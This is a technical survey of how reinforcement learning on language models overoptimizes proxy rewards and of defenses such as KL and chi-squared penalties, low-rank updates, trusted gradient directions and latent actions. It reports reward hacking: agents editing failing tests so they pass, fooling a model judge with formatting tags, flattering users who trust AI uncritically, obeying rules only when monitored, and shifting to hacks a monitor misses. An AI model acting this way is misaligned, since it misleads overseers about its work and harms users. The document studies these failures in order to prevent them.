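Because a language model can produce any string, developers usually restrict it with a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model, which works like a soft learned manifold. Raising an output's probability from q to nearly one produces a divergence of about log(1/q) nats, which is about 7 nats for an output the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts and about 21 for one it writes once in a billion.

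The penalty should therefore work best against exploits that the base model almost never produces. How much it helps also depends on how large the proxy's errors can get.

### How far training can go before quality falls

Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

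They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n moves the policy log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the base model, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

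d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model (β here is not the penalty weight). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.

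In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the base model but did not improve the gold score at that distance. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model, as measured by KL, than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

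Proxy exploitation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

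### How large a budget the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the KL budget should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a budget of K nats, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. Whatever the training method, the average true reward can then exceed the base model's by at most

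σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K holds because a shift of K nats can raise the average of a normal quantity by at most σ√(2K). The part with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the data give no information about other answers. The best of N normal numbers is typically no more than σ√(2 log N) above the average.

Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), a larger budget can't raise this limit, and the optimizer can use the extra budget to fit the proxy's errors. If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons support a budget of about 5.3 nats and a million support about 9.9, so a hundred times as much data doesn't quite double the budget.

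They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. However, the theory assumes normally distributed rewards, and a budget of a few nats can be far less safe when extreme values are more common.

### When the proxy correlates with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, gives conditions under which staying close to the base policy must help. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. An r-correlated proxy can still be very wrong in situations the base policy never reaches.

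Their guarantee measures distance with the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of π(x)/base(x) − 1 over outputs x drawn from the new policy π. If we measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The bound follows from writing the standardized proxy as r times the standardized true reward plus an error. Under the base policy, this error is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ², so the error can contribute at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the proxy's gain. The rest of the gain must come from r times the true reward, and dividing that remainder by r gives the bound.

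Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the error accounts for at most 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of the increase, so the true reward has risen by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the error could account for 1.8, which is more than the whole increase, so the bound no longer rules out a fall in the true reward.

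Chi-squared divergence penalizes outputs that are very rare under the base model much more heavily than KL divergence does. Suppose a trained model produces a certain kind of nonsense in 1% of its outputs, while the base model produces it in one of every billion. This adds only about 0.16 nats to the KL divergence but about 100,000 to χ².

The guarantee also requires measuring distance by the states that the two policies visit, not just the actions they choose in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy puts a high weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, but they can differ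 for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

The researchers tested these ideas in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best weight found for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat answers | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
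| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as above | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell well below the base policy's in every environment. Penalizing changes in actions prevented this but brought no clear improvement on the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalizing changes in the states visited worked much better for glucose, nearly as well as training on the true reward. On the pandemic task it achieved only a small part of the possible gain, probably because the best policies differed too much from the base policy.

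For chat answers, the difference between χ² and KL was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers also needed the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have, to pick the best penalty weights. In their tests, though, χ² gave good results over a wider range of weights.

### Staying where the reward model has data

The KL penalty measures distance from the base model, but the reward model's accuracy depends on which answers it saw in training. Uehara and colleagues treated the two separately for DNA sequences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for text.

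Their reward model has a second output that predicts which token (a word or word fragment) would come next in the answers the reward model was trained on. They call a token *supported* if this prediction gives it more than a tiny probability. An answer is supported only if all its tokens are.

Whether an answer was supported turned out to be a useful sign of whether to trust the reward model. The researchers compared answers produced during reinforcement learning with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 75.91% of the time for supported answers, but only 58.10% of the time for unsupported ones, which is not much better than chance. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

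Dai and colleagues' method changes the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each partial answer. It assigns unsupported tokens the lowest possible value and changes the values of supported tokens only to account for unsupported tokens that might follow them. They prove that an idealized version keeps improving until it reaches the highest-scoring policy that uses only supported tokens. An ordinary KL penalty, by contrast, discourages every departure from the base model, including those the reward model could score accurately.

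In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter language model and three sizes of proxy, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score. The method reached a higher gold score than an ordinary KL penalty, two ways of combining several reward models, and a method that caps the proxy reward. It also avoided overoptimization at distances from the base model where the KL penalty did not.

However, the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported comparisons. An optimizer can find those errors using only supported tokens, and the convergence proof does not rule this out because it concerns the reward model's score. The method also checks tokens one at a time, so an answer made entirely of supported tokens could still be unusual as a whole.

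### Rare answers with enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues show that a model can exploit its reward heavily even with a very small KL divergence from the base model if the reward's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows.

Suppose the true utility is about the same for every answer, and the error X satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. The average error under the base model is 2. Only one answer in 100 million has an error above 10,000, but those errors average 20,000. Now suppose training raises the probability of these answers to 0.001, keeping their relative probabilities the same. The KL divergence is

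0.001 · log(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999 / 0.99999999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

The average error rises by about 20 (0.001 × 20,000). The proxy reward is therefore much higher, but 99.9% of answers come from almost the same distribution as before, and the average true utility hardly changes.

The optimizer can also get the same increase with a smaller KL divergence. If it gives a probability of 0.00001 to answers with errors above a million, the average again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

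A light tail prevents this. If P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ instead, moving a probability of 0.001 beyond 10,000 takes about 10 nats and raises the average by only about 10. With 0.0105 nats, the average can rise by at most about 0.15.

The chi-squared penalty would also respond differently to the heavy-tailed example, because the shift with a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats has a χ² of about 100. But the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* doesn't apply here, because the errors in this example have infinite variance, so their correlation with the true reward is undefined.

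Kwa and colleagues also show that the optimal policy's average true utility grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero, provided that the true utility and the error are independent and light-tailed and the utility has no upper limit. For example, if the true utility and the error are both normal with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility.

It matters a great deal here that the reward's error is independent of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward equals quality for answers with quality above 1 or below −1, but has a large normal error for those in between. Very high rewards then nearly always go to middling answers with large errors, so selecting for still higher rewards stops improving average quality once it reaches about 1. The falling gold scores that Gao and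 colleagues observed suggest that real errors aren't both independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is a likelier reason than heavy tails.

Two public reward models showed no clear evidence of heavy-tailed rewards. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

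They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one they found in 1% of outputs would increase the KL divergence from the base model by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it would be a very poor exploit. But their search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could easily have missed a better one.

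A reward with an upper limit can't have a heavy upper tail, so clipping the reward is a simple defense. But clipping can create a new error. If it also sets a lower limit, for example, an agent that trades shares would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one when both fall below that limit.

### Imitating people who would never do something

A developer who uses a KL penalty also assumes that the base model is a safe reference. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that learned to imitate trusted people. The developer may hope that a policy close to this model is also close to the people the model imitates.

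A policy can stay close to an imitator that models people well and still be far from the people themselves. Suppose the people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator has seen too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good model of the people by the usual measure, since KL(people ‖ imitator) is only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the harmful action.

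Their main theorem shows how an optimizer could use such leftover probability. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of people's behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's actions well.
2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first chance to send an email to the White House.
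3. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until this event, and afterwards does whatever earns a nearly maximal reward.
4. The two programs have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can favor the first over the second. The imitator prefers the first only because it is shorter.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight. Applying this comparison to every program in the imitator's mixture shows that the imitator gives the switch to reward-seeking a probability of at least about one in a million. The switch therefore adds at most about 14 nats to a trained policy's total KL divergence from the imitator, however long the new behavior lasts.

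More training data helps very little. It can increase the penalty only by including more of the simple events, so that the next unprecedented event takes more code to describe, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

No real language model is an ideal imitator of this kind. The theorem also matters for safety only if getting nearly maximal reward requires bad behavior. The researchers assume it does because the reward is imperfect.

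### The silent teacher

To see whether real models show anything similar, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base model, Mixtral, also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model rated the reply. The training system limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token conversation.

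The agents learned to say nothing, because when the teacher was silent the student often was too, and an empty reply earned the neutral reward of 0.5. Short replies also left room for more replies. With 20 nats, the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit more in.

Most of the KL divergence arose at the start of the conversation. Once the transcript contained a few empty lines, the base model predicted more of them, so continuing added very little divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, empty lines were as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats they were more frequent in the longer ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total KL divergence, not just the average per token.

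GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged which teacher was better.

| Comparison | Less optimized teacher judged better | Less optimized teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is less strict than it sounds, because it allows a policy to settle on behavior that the base model shows about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the base model probably assigned this behavior too high a probability.

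The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is a simple behavior whether or not it earns a high reward. The evidence is also limited to three agents per budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat agent, which earned much less reward, as insufficiently optimized.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. Suppose there are two actions, and three models give the first probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the second probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.1, and it asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

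If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the people. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people would never take, so no policy with a finite KL budget can take it.

The imitator's requests for help also become less frequent as it learns. However, nobody has a practical version of this method for language models. Training several models and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a start, but this fails if none of them captures the correct explanation. The method also excludes unfamiliar actions that would have been improvements, which may limit a system meant to do better than people.

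### Exploits that are already probable

Many rewards for coding agents are pass or fail. These rewards have no heavy tail, and an exploit may consist entirely of ordinary code. Suppose that on a hard task the base model writes a correct fix once in 100,000 attempts and edits the failing test once in 1,000. Both pass and receive a reward of 1. The optimal policy therefore keeps their original ratio at any penalty weight, so edited tests remain 100 times as common as correct fixes.

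Figures like these are plausible because base models learn from code written by people, who sometimes skip failing tests or loosen a check so that a program passes. An edit to a test can also be very short, and once the model has started one, the remaining tokens are easy to predict. A correct fix may require getting many specific choices right. Gao and colleagues made the general point that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

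The reference model may also have learned an exploit in earlier training, such as the habit Gui found in coding models of searching for existing answers. If developers train such a model further and use its starting version as the reference, the penalty makes the habit harder to remove.

The other restrictions don't obviously help. The tokens in an edited test are likely to be supported, and a cautious imitator would exclude the edit only if the people it imitates never edited tests. To make the correct fix more common, the developer needs a reward that distinguishes it from the exploit, such as one from a test the agent can't change.

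### Regularizing the gradient

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep training where the proxy reward is accurate without tying the model to its starting point. Like Kim and Sim in their work on images, they reason that exploits often depend on sharp peaks in the reward. If true quality changes smoothly but the proxy gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

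Their method maximizes

average proxy reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²,

where the gradient describes how the average reward changes with the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the model have little effect on the reward. It requires computing the gradient a second time at slightly altered parameters. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds anyway.

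They compared it with the KL penalty on school mathematics problems. One reward used fixed rules to check the final answer and its format. The other was a score from 1 to 5 from a small language model that was given the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved by models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
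|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger model almost stopped solving problems when a language model was the judge. Ackermann and colleagues saw models get undeserved credit from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model. With the more accurate rules, it helped neither model and made the smaller one worse. The gradient penalty did best in every column, although the figures for the larger model come from single runs.

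The gradient penalty also did best on general instructions. A 3-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano both judged these comparisons and supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so the result may partly reflect its biases.

Another experiment suggests that moving further from the original model doesn't always increase proxy exploitation. The researchers kept a KL penalty but regularly reset its reference to the current model, so the policy could move further away over time. On a summarization task, this raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as measured by a gold reward model. In theory, resetting the reference i times leads to the same optimum as dividing the penalty weight by i, but no fixed weight they tried did as well. During training, the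 reward model's error fell along with the sharpness. But the resets didn't help a larger model from another family.

The theory covers policies with continuous, normally distributed actions, so it doesn't directly apply to text. More importantly, a reward can be flat and still be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues didn't find such a case, but an agent that edits a test to pass it may be one. The agent would pass however it worded the edit, so small changes to its behavior would make little difference to its reward.

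### Stricter training beforehand

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues reported in *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026) that keeping a model closer to its reference during initial training can make later reward hacking worse. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data, with the constraint set to three strengths (β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38). They then used reinforcement learning to raise its score from three smaller reward models, and measured true performance as accuracy on school mathematics.

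To measure the damage, they divided the proxy and true rewards each by its starting value, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the positive differences over the run. The totals rose with strictness, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The proposed explanation is that strict training makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves the later optimizer fewer ways to improve true performance and pushes it towards the reward models' errors.

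The evidence for this is weak. The penalty during reinforcement learning also grew with β, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training. The measured variety of the models' answers was almost the same at all three levels. The proof in the appendix shows variety increasing with β, which is the opposite of what the paper claims.

The damage measure is also hard to interpret. The difference was negative for most of each run, and at the lowest strictness it briefly reached about −3 million, presumably because one of the starting values was close to zero. The total excludes these negative periods. With only one reported run at each level, chance could also explain the order of the results. A better test would vary the strictness of the earlier training while holding the later penalty fixed, and repeat each run several times.

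## Restricting a language model's updates, actions or prompts

A KL penalty penalizes a language model for moving away from its base model but still lets it change in any direction. Developers can instead rule out most directions by letting training adjust only a small set of numbers or words. They can restrict changes to the model's parameters, the actions it chooses among, or the prompt that instructs it. Whether any of these restrictions limits exploitation depends on where the small set comes from.

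### Low-rank updates

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of numbers x, which represents part of the text, into another list Wx. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, leaves W unchanged and trains an addition made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank r, B has r columns and A has r rows, so at rank 1 training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) reports that on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA trained 37.7 million new ones and did about as well as training the whole model.

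This restriction allows every change of rank r, and training favors whichever ones raise the reward. It doesn't draw on any examples of good behavior.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that even rank-1 updates matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Rank 1 was enough because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, or at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 update had about 3 million parameters.

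Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix acts along them. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share. The base model's weights and the random matrices therefore determine which directions an update can take.

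Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, and to 95% by training 120. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training has to store every detail of its examples, whereas in reinforcement learning only the features that correlate with high reward add up over many samples. But exploits also correlate with high reward, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a small update to exclude them.

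The form of the update doesn't rule out exploits either. At rank 1, the update adds b(aᵀx) to the matrix's output, where x is the input and a and b are vectors. The vector a detects a feature of the input, and b determines how the output changes when that feature is present. A rule such as "if the prompt contains an answer key, copy it" has the same structure, although a real network may need several layers to carry it out.

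Small updates do allow one kind of guarantee, which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) develops using TinyLoRA. A simplified version shows the idea. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each allow at most 2²⁰⁸ different policies. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and there are 7,500 random training problems. By a standard counting argument, there is then a 95% chance that no policy's average reward on new problems of the same kind is more than

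√((208 log 2 + log 20) / 15,000) ≈ 0.10

below its average on the training problems. But this reward is the proxy. If a policy earned it by exploiting the grader, the bound implies that the exploit will work nearly as well on new problems.

### Does hacking depend on the rank?

No published experiment appears to compare reward hacking at different LoRA ranks with everything else held fixed. However, a low rank doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained models at rank 32 without a KL penalty, and some came to exploit the reward in at least 80% of the cases where they could.

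Studies of other unwanted behavior offer no sign that lower ranks are safer. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) used rank 8 at every stage of training, and reinforcement learning still strengthened their model's tendency to obey a company rule only when monitored. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model became more broadly misaligned at rank 1 than at rank 64 after supervised training on insecure code. The paper attributes this to how thoroughly the model learned the coding task at each rank. Two smaller models showed little misalignment at any rank.

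A proper comparison would also have to check that training worked at each rank. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard mathematics was 79.3% at rank 1 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128. A low hacking rate in a model whose accuracy had fallen this far would not show that rank 128 was safe. Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate separately for each rank and found almost identical progress at different ranks.

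### Trusted directions

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, learn the allowed directions from examples of honest work. They first used singular value decomposition to split the change in each parameter matrix during training into pairs of directions. In each pair, one direction describes the input that triggers the change, and the other how the output then moves.

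Deng and colleagues compared the strongest output direction after 20 and 80 training steps, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when the two directions coincide. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a run without hacking. In a run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in a few layers the similarity fell below 0.1. They conclude that hacking arises when training drifts away from a stable path. But hacking could also cause the drift, because a model that switches from solving problems to using a loophole has to change in a new way.

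Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, tries to prevent the drift:

1. Train the model for a few steps on clean, supervised examples.
2. Decompose the resulting change in each matrix and keep the K strongest output directions, with strengths σ₁ to σ_K.
3. During reinforcement learning, compute the usual gradient G and replace it with UΛUᵀG.

The columns of U are the K trusted directions. Λ is a diagonal matrix with one weight per trusted direction, equal to that direction's strength divided by the sum of all K strengths. For example, if K is 2 and the strengths are 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the original gradient has components of 4 along each trusted direction and 10 along some other direction, the new gradient has components of 3 and 1 along the trusted directions and 0 along the other.

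This resembles the projection that removed most of the noise in the linear reconstruction example, but it acts on parameter changes instead of images. It limits how the output can move but not which inputs trigger the movement, so the model could learn to use a trusted response at the wrong time. For example, a direction that helps the model state a final answer might also help it state an answer obtained through a loophole.

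Deng and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, with 24,379 mathematics problems and a loophole in the prompt. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole. With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps. At rank 1 (K = 1), the proxy reward did not reach that level in 400 steps. Ranks 5 and 10 delayed hacking until about step 200.

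The table shows the true reward at its peak and after one and two passes through the training data. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that favors flat regions. The gradient penalty comes from Ackermann and colleagues.

| Training | Peak | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
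| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Every run also had a small KL penalty, which did not prevent the exploit in ordinary training. The higher ranks reached slightly higher peaks, but the exploit appeared sooner. If the reported batch size counts individual answers, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column stops at about the point where hacking begins at ranks 5 and 10.

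Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the later collapse. Ordinary training peaked within 0.04 of the best result in the table, so a developer with loophole-free test problems could get most of the gain by stopping training at the peak. The trusted directions already require clean examples, and the developer could use some of them as test problems.

It is also unclear how much the clean examples contribute. The method discards most of the gradient and, above rank 1, shrinks what remains, so slower learning might explain part of the delay. A comparison with randomly chosen directions would help settle this, but Deng and colleagues don't report one. They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole.

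*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its method lets the model learn to hack during training, but confines that behavior to a part of the network that the developer then removes. It needs a monitor, but the monitor has to recognize only some of the hacks. When the researchers instead penalized the hacks that the monitor caught, the model switched almost entirely to ones the monitor missed. Removing that part of the network reduced hacking more than any other method they tested, and the model was still better at the task than before training.

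### Choosing latent actions instead of words

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model's actions are tokens, and training can raise the probability of any string that earns reward. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, 2019) instead uses two networks. One reads the conversation and chooses a latent vector z, and the other, the decoder, turns z into a reply. Both first learn from human conversations, and reinforcement learning then changes only the network that chooses z.

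This is the closest counterpart in language to searching a generator's range. In the main version, z is a set of 10 choices with 20 options each, or about 10¹³ combinations. The decoder can still produce unusual strings by chance, but training can make a reply more common only by choosing a z that leads to it.

They tested the method on two sets of conversations. The first has 5,805 dialogues in which people negotiate over how to divide a few objects. The agent practices this task against a simulated partner. The second has 10,438 dialogues in which an assistant provides travel and other information, and a script checks whether the assistant's replies include everything the user asked for. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts human replies, so lower is better.

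| Model | Negotiation reward | Perplexity | Distinct replies | Assistant success | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before | 3.75 | 5.23 | 109 | 61.0% | 3.98 |
| Word-level, after | 7.61 | 8.23 | 5 | 79.1% | 17.11 |
| Latent actions, before | 2.65 | 5.35 | 58 | 57.4% | 4.05 |
| Latent actions, after | 7.27 | 6.14 | 202 | 79.2% | 5.22 |

The word-level negotiator exploited the simulated partner by insisting on the hat and the ball until the partner gave in, using only five different sentences across all the test scenarios. The word-level assistant learned to string together train numbers, places and days, which satisfied the script without forming sentences. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human replies, fell from 18.9 to 1.4.

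Latent actions earned about the same reward with much less damage to the language, though BLEU still fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Mixing in more supervised training also improved the word-level assistant's language but limited its reward. Zhao and colleagues read the negotiation transcripts and found that the latent-action agent used several strategies, such as asking what the other side wanted.

These experiments measured language quality directly, but not hacking. The latent-action negotiator trained against the same flawed partner, and nobody tested whether it did as well against people. Fluent sentences can exploit a simulated partner as effectively as clumsy ones. The results show that the restriction removed exploits that depended on bad language, but not how much of the remaining reward was genuine.

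Reinforcement learning was unstable and often broke down when the latent vector z was a list of normally distributed numbers instead of discrete choices. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the search left the region on which the decoder had trained, just as a search can leave an image generator's typical region. A search over discrete choices can't drift arbitrarily far.

The decoder worked better when it was trained on latent vectors like those it would later receive. The usual method supplies vectors from a network that takes the correct reply as input. Using vectors chosen from the conversation alone reduced perplexity before reinforcement learning from 80.41 to 5.35 on the negotiation data. Kabkab and colleagues had used a similar idea for images, training the generator on the vectors that the search found.

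Later systems apply latent actions to more general language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two, BWArea and CoLA. In both, one network learns latent actions by inferring what action leads from one piece of text to the next, and a second network, a "language world model", turns chosen actions back into text. Researchers have tried both only at moderate scale. *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026) extends the approach to models that also process images, and replaces the vocabulary with a small codebook of actions.

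Systems that use continuous latent vectors as reasoning steps still have to control where they search. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for exploring the latent space without limits, so it makes the space smoother and adds a reward for coherent content. *INTACT* (2026) freezes the language model and trains only the network that supplies its latent vectors, but still includes a training term that keeps the model's output close to what it would produce without those vectors.

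### Prompts that describe the exploit

A developer can also leave all the parameters alone and optimize the instructions. Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, a method in which one language model improves the prompt of another:

1. Choose a prompt from a pool that starts with a single one.
2. Give it to the model that performs the task, and collect answers and rewards on ten training examples.
3. Show these to a stronger model and ask it to write a better prompt.
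4. If the new prompt earns more on the same examples, test it on 50 others and add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average on the 50 test examples.

The search covers the prompts that the stronger model will write, and that model learned from human text and safety training. Biddulph and Carroll noticed that it seemed reluctant to suggest exploits, so they also ran versions in which they explicitly asked it to look for exploits.

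They compared GEPA with reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same 30-billion-parameter model to perform the tasks:

- In *Hinted MMLU*, half of the multiple-choice questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the reward follows the hint.
- In *Targeted Sycophancy*, users ask whether a delusional idea is true. The model earns reward for agreeing, but only with users whose past conversations show that they trust AI uncritically.
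- In *Word Chain*, the model links words through common phrases and must then criticize its own answer. The grader reads the criticism, so leaving it out raises the score.

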